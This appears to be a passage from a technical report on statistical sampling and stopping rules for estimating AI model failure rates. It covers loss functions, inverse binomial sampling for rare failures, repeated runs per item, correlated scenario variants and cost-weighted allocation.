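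The relative-error rules give more weight to small rates. Choi reports that Robbins and Siegmund proposed a purely sequential rule of this type in 1974, and that for any fixed rate its risk approaches the minimum as the cost per item falls. At a fixed cost per item, it performs poorly for rates near 0 or 1. Cabilio and Robbins (1975), in *Sequential Estimation of p with Squared Relative Error Loss*, use the loss that Choi later adopted. Cabilio (1977), in *Sequential Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, finds the same weakness and addresses it with a uniform prior. The best rule under that prior has a maximum sample size, so sampling eventually stops even if no failures occur.

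Frey's rule (2010) aims for a confidence interval of a chosen width. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei, 2017) describes the rule as adding k failures and k passes to the observed counts and stopping when the estimated standard error is small enough. The recommended values of k range from 4 to 14. For a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points, k is 6. By that formula, a run with no failures stops after 91 items, about twice as many as under the absolute-error rule with one failure and one pass added.

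Yaacoub and colleagues derive their own rule by trading off the average number of items against the probability that the interval misses the true rate, averaged over a prior. In one of their examples, with the same half-width of 5 points, the rule never stops before item 59 and always stops by item 561. They prove that such limits exist for symmetric beta priors and conjecture the same for any prior. When they set all the methods to cover the true rate at least 95% of the time in the worst case, a fixed sample needed up to almost eight times as many items as their rule, depending on the true rate.

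The rule produces good intervals but wasn't meant for point estimates, so an evaluator shouldn't report the midpoint of their interval as the failure rate. With a half-width of 5 points, the midpoint is always at least 5%, even after a run with no failures, because a lower midpoint would waste part of the interval on impossible negative rates.

### A fixed sample for the largest possible variance

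A pass-or-fail result has its highest variance, 0.25, when the failure rate is 50%, so an evaluator can avoid stopping rules by planning for that rate. At the constructed prices, this takes 100 items under absolute error and 120 under squared error. The plan needs no pilot and only one round of testing. It also removes the bias, because the sample size is set before testing and cannot depend on the results.

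Vardi (1979), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Certain Sequential Estimators*, notes that the risk of any fixed sample can be far above the minimum when the variance has no upper limit, which is one of the classical reasons for sampling sequentially. This argument is much weaker for pass-or-fail results because their variance is bounded. Under squared error, the total risk of 120 items is at most $24,000, whatever the failure rate.

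Checking the plan under absolute error requires the average size of the error in a binomial sample, for which the normal approximation becomes unreliable at low rates. Abraham de Moivre found an exact formula in the eighteenth century. If v is the smallest whole number greater than np, the average absolute error of the sample mean is

(2v/n)(1 − p) × P(exactly v failures in n items).

For 100 items and a true rate of 10%, the average error is 2.37 percentage points. The expected penalty is about $11,870 and the items cost $10,000, so the total risk is about $21,870. The lowest risk of any fixed sample is about $21,130, at 70 or 71 items, so the worst-case plan's risk is about 3% higher.

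At a true rate of 2%, the worst-case plan of 100 items has a risk of $15,360. This is 21% above the risk at 43 items, the number given by the formula for n*. The risk is lower still at 50 items, where De Moivre's formula gives $12,280, and the worst-case plan is 25% above that. Under squared error, the risk at 120 items is 13% above the minimum when the true rate is 10% and 93% above it when the true rate is 2%.

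The next table compares the worst-case plan with the sequential rule that adds one failure and one pass. The sequential figures are calculated from the exact probability of every possible stopping point and exclude the cost of rounds.

| Plan | Absolute, 10% | Absolute, 2% | Squared, 10% | Squared, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed sample, if p were known | $21,130 | $12,280 | $14,400 | $6,720 |
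| Fixed sample for p = 50% | $21,870 | $15,360 | $16,320 | $12,940 |
| Sequential, one of each added | $21,750 | $12,500 | $15,270 | $6,590 |

At a true failure rate of 10% and under absolute-error loss, testing one item at a time saves about $120 over the fixed sample, before counting the price of each round. The rule can't stop before item 44, so the evaluator can run the first 44 items together. Another 28 items follow on average, and checking after each one would cost about $4,200 at the earlier price of $150 per round, so the fixed sample is clearly better. At a true rate of 2%, the saving is about $2,900 and only about seven further items follow on average, so the sequential rule is worth using even at $150 per round. Under squared-error loss, the saving at 2% is about $6,400.

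(The sequential rule at 2% under squared error does slightly better than the best fixed sample. It spends few items on clean runs, where the error is only two points, and more on the samples with several failures, where the error tends to be larger.)

An evaluator who expects a rate of roughly 10% to 50% can therefore use the worst-case fixed sample and lose little. If the rate may well be 2% or lower, a sequential rule saves a substantial amount at these prices, but the evaluator should first check whether the loss function gives small rates enough weight.

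### Why these losses forgive missing a rare failure

Under absolute-error loss, an evaluator who reports a 0% failure rate when the true rate is 2% incurs a $10,000 penalty. If the evaluator stopped after a pilot of 10 items with no failures, the total cost is $11,000, which is less than the $12,280 for the best fixed sample at the same true rate. Given the evaluator's own prices, stopping early is therefore not a mistake at 2%, although it was very harmful at 10%.

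De Moivre's formula explains why, since it shows that the sample mean's average error is 2p(1 − p)^n when n is below 1/p. For small n this is nearly 2p, whereas always reporting zero gives an error of exactly p. A small sample usually contains no failures, but when it does contain one, the estimate is far too high. At a true rate of 2%, the sample mean needs 35 items to have a smaller average error than reporting zero without any testing.

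When the cost of items is included, the true failure rate must be even higher for testing to be worthwhile. Under absolute error, reporting zero without testing anything has a lower total cost than any fixed sample if the true rate is below about 2.7%. Under squared error the limit is about 4%, because squaring gives small errors even less weight. The evaluator doesn't know the true rate, so neither figure is a reason to skip the evaluation. They do show that, at the constructed prices, almost any sample costs more than it is worth for distinguishing a 2% failure rate from zero.

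Whether this is acceptable depends on the decision. In the staffing example that gave the absolute-error weight, a company with 50,000 requests would face 1,000 unplanned failures at $10 each. That $10,000 may well be less than the cost of testing another hundred items. If each failure gave someone usable help with a weapon, $10 per failure would be absurdly low, and adding pseudo-counts would not correct it, because they only make the sample larger than the stated loss can justify.

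The Linex loss doesn't solve this either, although it was chosen to penalise underestimates. With the constructed constants, reporting zero at a true rate of 2% costs about $3,300, less than under absolute error, because the loss's exponential growth has hardly begun at an error of two percentage points. An evaluator could raise the weight on all errors, but would then pay for needless precision at higher rates. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* instead measures the error as a fraction of the true rate, so a report of zero is a 100% error whether the model fails one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

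## Rare failures and relative error

How much an error of one percentage point matters depends on the failure rate. If a model fails on 20% of a company's 50,000 requests, an estimate of 19% misses 500 of the 10,000 failures. If it fails on only 0.5%, there are 250 failures, and an estimate of 1.5% triples that number. An estimate of zero is only half a point too low, but it implies that the model never fails.

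Relative error is the error divided by the true rate, (p̂ − p)/p, where p̂ is the reported rate. In the three cases above it is −5%, +200% and −100%.

### More items for rarer failures

The relative squared-error loss is A(p̂/p − 1)². The sample mean has variance p(1 − p)/n, and dividing this by p² gives an expected relative squared error of (1 − p)/(np). The risk is therefore

R(n) = A(1 − p)/(np) + cn,

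and setting its derivative to zero gives

n* = √(A(1 − p)/(cp)).

As with ordinary squared error, the minimum risk is 2cn*. In the constructed example, A is now $100,000, so reporting zero or twice the true rate costs $100,000 and a relative error of 10% costs $1,000. An item still costs $100. The table compares the resulting sample sizes with those from the earlier prices, and its last two columns describe the relative-error sample.

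| Failure rate | n*, squared error | n*, absolute error | n*, relative squared error | Expected failures | Standard error as a share of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72 | 71 | 95 | 9.5 | 31% |
| 1% | 24 | 34 | 315 | 3.1 | 56% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 16 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 100% |

Squared and absolute error lead to smaller samples as failures become rarer. Relative error leads to larger ones, because it is equivalent to ordinary squared error with a weight of A/p². That weight is $10 million at a failure rate of 10% and $100 billion at 0.1%.

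Relative precision still gets worse as failures become rarer, even though the sample grows. When p is small, the relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Finding a failure costs c/p on average, which is $1,000 at a 10% failure rate and $100,000 at 0.1%, so it is worth paying to find fewer of them at the lower rate.

With 1,000 items and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the evaluator has a 37% chance of seeing no failures, a 37% chance of seeing one and a 26% chance of seeing more. If exactly one item fails, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.0025% to 0.56%, so its upper end is more than 200 times its lower end. After spending $100,000, the evaluator knows little more than that the rate is below about half a percent.

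At these prices, testing is not worthwhile when the failure rate is 0.1%. Reporting zero without testing costs $100,000, while the best fixed sample has a total risk of about $200,000. The two options break even at a failure rate of about 0.4%, where the best sample has 500 items and contains two failures on average. Changing A or c moves the break-even rate, but the best sample at that rate still contains two failures on average. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with $100 items is therefore justified only if reporting zero would cost the evaluator $400,000 or more.

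### A run that does not end

A pilot with no failures ends the evaluation too early under absolute error but prolongs it under relative error, where the formula for n* divides by the observed failure rate. Because that rate is zero, the target sample size is infinite, and testing continues at least until the first failure.

After k failures in n items, the stopping condition n ≥ √(A(1 − p̂)/(cp̂)) simplifies to

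kn ≥ (A/c)(1 − p̂).

When failures are rare, testing therefore stops once the number of failures times the number of items reaches about A/c, which is 1,000 here. With one failure the rule stops at item 999, with two at item 498 and with ten at item 89. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that the first 999 items contain no failure. The evaluator then has to test another 1,000 items on average to find one, at a cost of $100,000, and would never stop testing a model that never failed.

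The bias also reverses. Samples with more failures now end sooner, so the average report is too high.

The evaluator therefore needs a budget cap, a maximum number of items set before testing. A natural cap is A/c items, because testing that many costs as much as the loss from reporting zero. Adding 1/n to the observed rate in the stopping condition gives almost the same cap, since a run with no failures then ends at item 999. *Purely sequential bounded-risk point estimation of the negative binomial mean* (Mukhopadhyay and Bapat, 2017) uses a similar correction for count data such as weeds per plot. It adds n^(−γ) to the sample mean, and its proof that the risk approaches the intended level requires γ to be above 1. With γ = 1.1, a run with no failures in our example would last about 2,150 items.

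If a run reaches the cap without a failure, the evaluator can give an upper limit for the failure rate but can't estimate it with any relative accuracy. The chance of seeing no failures in n items falls below 5% when the failure rate is above roughly 3/n. A run of 1,000 items without a failure therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3%, but it doesn't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one in a million. With a cap of 300 items, the upper limit is 1.0% after no failures and about 1.6% after one. These limits assume that the items are drawn independently from the stated population.

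### Stopping at a fixed number of failures

Inverse binomial sampling fixes the number of failures instead of the number of items. J. B. S. Haldane proposed it in 1945, and it has three steps:

1. Choose a number of failures r, at least 3.
2. Test one item at a time until the r-th failure, and call the number of items tested N.
3. Report (r − 1)/(N − 1).

The estimate leaves out the last item because that item is always a failure, so r/N would be too high on average. Leaving it out makes the estimate exactly unbiased. The probability of stopping at item n is C(n − 1, r − 1)p^r(1 − p)^(n−r), where C counts the possible positions of the earlier failures. Multiplying this by the estimate, (r − 1)/(n − 1), turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The product equals p times the probability that the (r − 1)-th failure comes at item n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1 over all n, so the average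 estimate is p.

The relative error stays nearly constant when failures are rare because N increases as the failure rate falls. N is the sum of r independent waiting times, each with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p. N's standard deviation divided by its mean is therefore √((1 − p)/r), which hardly changes with p when p is small. If failures become ten times rarer, the run becomes about ten times longer, but its length varies by about the same percentage.

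The average relative squared error is below 1/(r − 2) for every p, a bound that *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error* (Mendo, 2009) takes from earlier work. With r = 5 it is below one third, so the root-mean-square error is below 58% of the true rate. When failures are rare, the estimate is within a factor of two of the true rate about 85% of the time. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) shows that there is an upper limit on the confidence any estimator based on this sampling scheme can guarantee, and constructs estimators that reach it. For five failures and a factor of two, the limit is about 87%.

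A run takes r/p items on average, which gives these costs at $100 an item:

| Failure rate | Items for r = 5 | Cost for r = 5 | Cost for r = 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | $5,000 | $65,000 |
| 1% | 500 | $50,000 | $650,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | $100,000 | $1.3 million |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | $500,000 | $6.5 million |

Individual runs can need many more items than the average. At a failure rate of 1%, about one run in twenty takes more than 900 items to reach the fifth failure.

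The dependence on 1/p comes from aiming for a fixed relative precision. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) show that a stopping rule can keep the relative mean squared error below ε² with about 1/(ε²p) items on average when ε is small. Like any precision target, this one does not account for the price of an item. At the constructed prices, the r that minimizes the approximate risk, A/(r − 2) + cr/p, is about 12 at a failure rate of 10%, 5 at 1% and 3 at 0.1%. So r = 5 is a good choice near 1%, but it is too small at 10%, where failures are cheap to find, and too large at 0.1%.

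### Mendo's guarantee for absolute error

Mendo derived a bound for the average size of the relative error, E|p̂ − p|/p. For r of at least 2, it is below

α_r = 2(r − 1)^(r−2) e^(−(r−1))/(r − 2)!

for every p between 0 and 1. The average relative error rises towards this bound as p falls, so the rarest failures are the worst case. With r = 5 the bound is 39%. Reducing it to 10% takes 65 failures, as in the last column of the table. For larger r, the bound is roughly 0.8/√(r − 1), so halving the error takes about four times as many failures.

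Inverse binomial sampling provides this guarantee with little more error than a fixed sample of the same average size, which the evaluator could choose only by already knowing p. By Mendo's formula, its average relative error is about 11% higher than the fixed sample's when r = 5 and failures are rare, and less than 1% higher when r = 65.

The proof assumes that items are independent, that the failure rate is constant, and that sampling always continues until the r-th failure. A budget cap violates the last assumption, and Mendo leaves its effect to future work.

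Chen (2019), in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling*, gives an error guarantee for testing that stops at a fixed number of failures or a maximum number of items, whichever comes first. The evaluator reports failures divided by items. With a chosen probability, either the absolute error is below one margin or the relative error is below another. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true rate or within 50% of it, Chen's sharper formula sets the limits at 50 failures and 1,666 items. At $100 per item, testing costs about $50,000 on average if the failure rate is 10%, and at most $166,600 at any rate. By comparison, a standard bound that ensures an error below one point at every rate requires 18,445 items.

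But this guarantee is weak for rare failures. Below a failure rate of 2%, a 50% relative error is less than one percentage point, so only the absolute margin matters. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% could receive any estimate from zero to just under 1.5% without violating the guarantee. To make the relative margin apply down to 0.5%, the evaluator would have to cut the absolute margin to a quarter of a point, which takes about four times as many items.

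### When an underestimate is worse

Mendo extended the result to asymmetric linear loss in *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling*. Suppose an estimate that is too low costs u times its relative error, and one that is too high costs v times its relative error. With r of at least 2 and the same estimate, (r − 1)/(N − 1), the expected loss is below

(u + v)α_r/2

for every p. If u is $100,000 and v is $20,000, five failures keep the expected loss below about $23,400.

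The bound depends on u and v only through their sum. An unbiased estimate is too low by the same amount, on average, as it is too high, so exchanging the two prices would not change the expected loss. Its weakness is that it isn't adjusted to reduce the more expensive kind of error. Mendo shows that when u and v are similar, the estimate is close to minimax, meaning it nearly minimizes the worst-case expected loss. With equal prices, its guarantee is within 1% of the best possible for r from 7 to 1,000. With the five-to-one prices above and r = 5, Mendo's equations give a better estimate of about 5.83/N when failures are rare. This is roughly 46% higher than the unbiased estimate and lowers the expected loss to about $17,000.

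Linex loss can also use relative error in place of ordinary error. Mendo mentions this version but doesn't analyse it. With a = −2.5 and b = $11,500, the loss is about $100,000 for reporting a rate of zero and about $18,200 for reporting twice the true rate, both close to the linear loss. The two losses differ more for small errors. A 20% underestimate costs $20,000 under the linear loss and about $1,700 under Linex, while a 20% overestimate costs $4,000 and about $1,200. Linex is therefore nearly symmetric for small errors, whereas the linear loss is five times as large for an underestimate as for an overestimate of any given size. With r = 5 and the unbiased estimate, the expected Linex loss approaches about $7,700 as failures become rare.

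A positive a is the wrong choice here because no guarantee can then hold for every p. The loss grows exponentially with overestimates, which can be arbitrarily large relative to p when p is small. With probability p^r, the first r items all fail, which makes the estimate 100% and the loss roughly b × exp(a/p). As p falls, that loss grows much faster than p^r shrinks.

Neither linear nor Linex loss distinguishes well between a large underestimate and a report of zero, because the relative error can't go below −100%. Mendo gives the example of a true rate of 1% and estimates of 1.9% and 0.1%. Both are off by 0.9 percentage points, but the first is 1.9 times the true rate and the second is a tenth of it. A third loss is the larger of p̂/p and p/p̂, minus one, so a tenfold error gives the same loss in either direction. If both directions are weighted equally, the estimate for this loss is √(r(r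 − 1))/N. The larger ratio then averages less than about 1.52 with five failures and less than 1.1 with 75. This loss may be the most suitable of the three for an evaluator who cares whether a dangerous failure happens once in a hundred or once in a thousand requests.

### Estimating the logarithm of the rate

Another way to measure proportional error is to estimate log p, the natural logarithm of the failure rate. For small errors, the squared error of log p is close to the relative squared error, but it grows without limit as an estimate approaches zero. Medin and colleagues adapt their Bayesian rule to this loss. With a uniform prior and k failures in n items, the expected reduction in squared error from one more item is

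(n − k + 1)/((k + 1)(n + 2)²).

Testing continues while this is at least a chosen threshold, which is c/A for minimum-risk estimation. With A/c = 1,000, a run with no failures ends at item 997, and a run with one failure ends at item 496, or at the failure itself if that comes later. The prior therefore keeps the target finite, so testing stops without a separate cap. After 997 items without a failure, converting the estimate of log p back to a rate gives about 0.056%. Because this estimate comes largely from the prior, the evaluator should also report the upper limit of 0.3%.

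Medin and colleagues compared this rule with a fixed sample and with inverse binomial sampling, using about 72 trials on average for each. They calculated the squared error of log p exactly, averaged over a uniform prior. It was 0.0328 for the threshold rule, 0.0489 for inverse binomial sampling with r = 10, and 0.0668 for the fixed sample. The comparison must cut off the longest runs of inverse binomial sampling, because their average length under this prior, which is the average of 10/p, would otherwise be infinite.

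Inverse binomial sampling did worse in their simulations of images with rates between 0.1% and 10.1%. For one test image, with an average of 3,000 trials per pixel, the squared error was 0.139 for the threshold rule, 0.208 for the fixed sample and 0.253 for inverse binomial sampling. The estimates were thus typically off by factors of about 1.45, 1.58 and 1.65, respectively. Inverse binomial sampling came last for all five images at both budgets tested. It uses most of the trials on pixels with the lowest rates, where each detection takes many trials, and leaves too few for the others.

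An evaluator who measures many categories of request on one budget faces the same problem and should prefer the threshold rule. Inverse binomial sampling is better when the estimate must have a stated relative precision at every failure rate and the budget can pay for it. At $100 an item, an average of 3,000 trials would cost $300,000 per category, so the simulated gains matter mainly for cheap items.

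### When direct sampling becomes too expensive

Observing five failures gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but still costs 5c/p on average. An evaluator with budget B can therefore expect to observe five failures only if the failure rate is at least 5c/B. The table uses a budget of $100,000 and the item prices from the start of the report.

| Price of an item | Lowest affordable failure rate |
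|---|---|
| $0.24 (a *PiSAs* scenario) | 0.0012%, or 1 in 83,000 |
| $10 (an AISI cyber task) | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| $100 (the constructed example) | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |
| $397 (a long task with GPT-6 Astra) | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

Evaluators may need to measure far lower rates if a model handles millions of requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At one in 100,000, feasibility depends on the price per item. Observing five failures would take about 500,000 items, which would cost about $5,000 at one cent each but $50 million at $100 each.

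For such rates, evaluators can extrapolate from outputs that come close to failing. They can also draw from a more failure-prone distribution and reweight the results, as in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). A third option is to shift the sampling budget towards partly written outputs that seem likely to fail, as Liu, Didier and colleagues propose in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026). Reweighted estimates can vary wildly or collapse if the substitute distribution rarely produces some kinds of failure that the original model does produce, even when the sample contains plenty of failures.

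## Repeated runs, related items and unequal costs

The formula for n* assumes that items are independent random draws from the population and all cost the same. In practice, evaluators run the same task several times, write many variants of one scenario, and mix chat requests that cost cents with agent tasks that cost hundreds of dollars. These practices change the variance of the estimate, the cost of the evaluation, or both.

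### Several runs of each item

A model may pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model fails on a run of item i. The failure rate p is the average of pᵢ over the population. The variance of a single result, p(1 − p), is the sum of two parts. V_between is the variance of pᵢ across items, and V_within is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between runs of the same item.

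If the evaluator draws n items and runs each one k times, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(V_between + V_within/k)/n.

Extra runs reduce only the second part, while extra items reduce both, but a new item may cost far more than a new run. Suppose an item costs c_item to write and check, and each run costs c_run. The total cost is n(c_item + k × c_run), and the minimum risk under squared error for a given k is

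2√(A(V_between + V_within/k)(c_item + k × c_run)).

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that depend on k, which are k × V_between × c_run and V_within × c_item/k. Their sum is smallest at

k = √(c_item × V_within/(c_run × V_between)).

This k gives the lowest variance for any budget, so it is also the best choice under absolute error.

In a constructed example, V_between is 0.05 and V_within is 0.04. They sum to 0.09, the variance at a 10% failure rate. A new item costs $300, a run costs $50, and the squared-error weight is still $5.76 million. The formula gives k = 2.2.

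| Runs per item | Best number of items | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | $26,900 |
| 2 | 32 | $25,400 |
| 3 | 28 | $25,600 |
| 5 | 25 | $27,100 |

A second run of each item saves about $1,500, or 6%. If the items already exist, c_item is zero and one run of each is best. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit of spreading a fixed number of runs over more questions. With 400 runs and a V_between five times V_within, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

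Since k must be a whole number, going from k to k + 1 runs is worthwhile only if k(k + 1) is less than the square of the value from the formula. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula. On its benchmark, a second run is worthwhile only when a new problem costs more than about seven times as much as a run. The paper puts this threshold at about 3.5 times, but that is where the formula's value passes 1.

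The stopping rule should treat the average of an item's k runs as one result. With two runs per item, the evaluator stops when n ≥ S√(A/$400), where S is the standard deviation of the item averages. A rule that counted each run as a separate $200 item would stop after about 25 items instead of 32.

A pilot with two runs per item can provide the estimates of within-item and between-item variance needed to choose k. Two runs of item i disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so V_within is half the proportion of items on which the runs disagree. That proportion is 8% in the example, so a 30-item pilot would show only two or three disagreements and give a rough estimate. However, the table shows that a slightly wrong k makes little difference. Pilditch uses a hierarchical Bayesian model for evaluations with repeated runs.

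For the same number of runs, a pilot that repeats items is more likely to show no failures than one that uses a new item for each run. In the example, ten items run twice each show no failures 22% of the time, compared with 12% for twenty items run once each.

The evaluator must also count failed runs, not items that failed at least once. In the example, 10% of runs fail, but 14% of items fail at least once in two runs, and more runs per item would raise the 14%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found this problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. A reader can estimate the rate per prompt, but not the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

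### How much agents vary between runs

The intraclass correlation, ρ = V_between/(V_between + V_within), is the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. It is 0.56 in the example. The higher it is, the less repeats help. The last column of this table applies the formula for k at the constructed prices of $300 and $50.

| Study | Task | ρ | Best runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
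| Zhou and colleagues | Programming problems | 0.59 to 0.95 | 1 to 2 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | FRAMES, questions that need several documents | 0.50 to 0.71 | 2 to 3 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GAIA, questions that need tools and several steps | 0.30 to 0.77 | 1 to 4 |
| *EVA-Bench* | Task completion by voice agents | 0.27 to 0.31 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode problems, under two prompts. On average, the five runs agreed on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to 0.3, and they warn that runs may vary more at higher temperatures.

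Results on harder tasks can vary more between runs. On the hardest GAIA questions, Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with a ρ of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a ρ of 0.63. *EVA-Bench* (2026) reports more variance between trials than between scenarios on all nine of its metrics. At a ρ of 0.3, four runs per item would lower the risk in the constructed example from $26,900 to about $22,200.

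Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with ten passes for each set-up. Scores from single passes varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, had a mean score of 34.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points between passes. Since all the passes used the same tasks, this spread reflects only V_within, which is about 0.11, or half the total variance. For Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, V_within is about a quarter of the total. Both estimates of V_within are rough because each rests on ten passes.

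On a single task there is no variance between items to measure, but runs can still differ widely. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found a typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs on their machine-learning score, larger than the 0.0095 range of averages across their six agent-model pairings.

Setting the temperature to zero may not reduce the total variance, as Miller (2024) shows in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V_between is 1/12 and V_within is 1/6. At temperature zero, a model that gives a one-word answer would always pass or always fail each question, so V_within would fall to zero but V_between would rise to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. In practice, the runs still differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points for some agents at temperature zero, and the success rate of DeepSWE-preview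 in one set-up fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. The evaluator should use the temperature at which people will use the model.

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores from three runs per safety prompt at temperature zero could have quite different failure rates under repeated sampling. The repeated tests also included higher temperatures, which may explain part of the difference. Broadwater also warns that faults in the service hosting a model can affect several runs at once, in which case the runs are not independent even for a given prompt.

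### Variants of one scenario

Evaluators often turn one scenario into many items by changing names, wording or language. If a model fails one variant, it is more likely to fail the others, so the variants carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. The design effect is the variance of the estimate divided by what it would be if the items were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the idea to Kish (1965) and gives the usual approximation for groups of m items as

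design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is now the correlation between results from the same scenario. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 variants per scenario and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so Kaur counts 1,000 such prompts as about 290 independent ones.

Correlated responses can provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, each prompt had 20 responses, with a correlation of 0.258 between responses to the same prompt. This made the study's 2,400 responses equivalent to 407 independent ones. Miller found that adjusting for related questions raised standard errors by a factor of 3.05 on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each question into several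 languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H.

A stopping rule that ignores the design effect stops too early. Suppose each scenario has eight variants, the correlation between them is 0.3, the failure rate is 10% and an item costs $100. The design effect is 3.1. The rule estimates a standard deviation near 0.3 and stops at about 72 items, or nine scenarios, but these provide only as much information as 23 independent items. The expected loss from error is $22,300 instead of $7,200, and adding the cost of the items brings the risk to $29,500. The best number of items is 72 × √3.1, or about 127, with a risk of about $25,400. Under absolute error, the evaluator would multiply n* by the cube root of the design effect instead.

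Clean runs also become more common. If failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, five scenarios with eight variants each show no failures 13% of the time, compared with 1.5% for 40 independent items. Pseudo-counts that end a clean run near item 40 therefore give much weaker protection than they do with independent items.

The simplest remedy is to treat the scenario as the item. The evaluator averages the results of the scenario's eight variants, counts $800 as the cost, and calculates S from the scenario averages, which already reflect the correlation. The formula for k then gives the best number of variants, which is five if a scenario costs $1,000 to build, each variant costs $100 to run, and the correlation is 0.3.

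Red-teaming can reduce the count further. If an expert tries a hundred prompts and bases each on the response to the previous one, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. An independent repetition would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first campaign.

### Groups with different costs

When items fall into groups with different costs or failure rates, the evaluator can choose how many to test from each. Let q be a group's share of the population, σ the standard deviation of its results and c its cost per item. The best number of items from each group is proportional to qσ/√c, a rule that Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, traces to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1934. Under squared error, minimizing the risk gives

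n = qσ√(A/c)

for each group, which is the group's share times the usual n*.

The next example divides the earlier population into short and long items. The overall failure rate is still 10%, and the average cost is still $100.

| Group | Share | Failure rate | Cost per item | Items in proportion to shares | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 5% | $40 | 54 | 66 |
| Long | 20% | 30% | $340 | 14 | 12 |

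Drawing items at random without regard to groups has a risk of $14,400. Fixing the groups' shares of the sample lowers it to about $13,600, and the best allocation lowers it to $13,400. The best allocation saves little more because the long items are more variable as well as more expensive. If the failure rate were 10% in both groups, the best allocation would lower the risk to $12,600.

The evaluator must then weight each group's failure rate by that group's share of the population. Under the best allocation, dividing all failures by all items would give 8.8% on average, because long items make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population.

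The groups' standard deviations are unknown at first. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes dividing runs among a test's questions in two steps. The evaluator first runs every question a few times to estimate its standard deviation, then divides the remaining runs in proportion to these estimates. A question whose first runs all agree has an estimated standard deviation of zero and gets no more runs. The same would happen to the short items above in 60% of ten-item pilots, so the evaluator should add pseudo-counts before dividing the remaining runs.

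### When failures cost more than passes

An agent that cannot solve a task may keep trying until it reaches a limit, so the average cost per item can rise with the failure rate p that the evaluator is trying to estimate. At the earlier averages for GPT-6 Astra, $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one, the average cost per item is $101 + $563 × p.

A higher failure rate therefore increases both the variance, which raises n*, and the cost per item, which lowers it. With the same squared-error weight, n* is about 57 at a failure rate of 10%, 67 at 30% and 61 at 50%. At a constant $100 per item, it would rise from 72 to 120 between 10% and 50%. The rising cost per item makes the number of items easier to plan, but not the testing bill, which rises from about $9,000 to $23,500 over the same range. The stopping rule should use the average cost of the items tested so far.

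Stopping when the money runs out biases the estimated failure rate slightly upward, because samples with more failures use up the budget sooner. With a $10,000 budget and a true failure rate of 10%, the bias is roughly half a percentage point if the evaluator finishes the last run.

Checking a batch before every run has finished is far more dangerous. Suppose passes take one hour and failures take three. An evaluator who starts 20 items together and checks the results after two hours sees only passes, and a rule without pseudo-counts would stop with an estimated failure rate of zero. The evaluator should wait for every run in the batch and set aside enough money to finish them. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) reserve enough for every selected run to reach its maximum length.

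### Why items need a random order

The sample mean estimates the population's failure rate only if the items are a random sample, and with a stopping rule this must hold at every point where testing might stop. Suppose an evaluator has 400 of the short items above and 100 of the long ones, and runs the short ones first to get quick results. The rule stops after about 52 items if the cost is set at $100, or after about 83 if it uses the average cost so far, $40. Either way, the evaluator has tested no long items and reports a failure rate of about 5% instead of 10%. The evaluator could not detect this error from the short items' results. Shuffling the whole list before testing prevents it, as does drawing every batch at random with fixed shares from each group.

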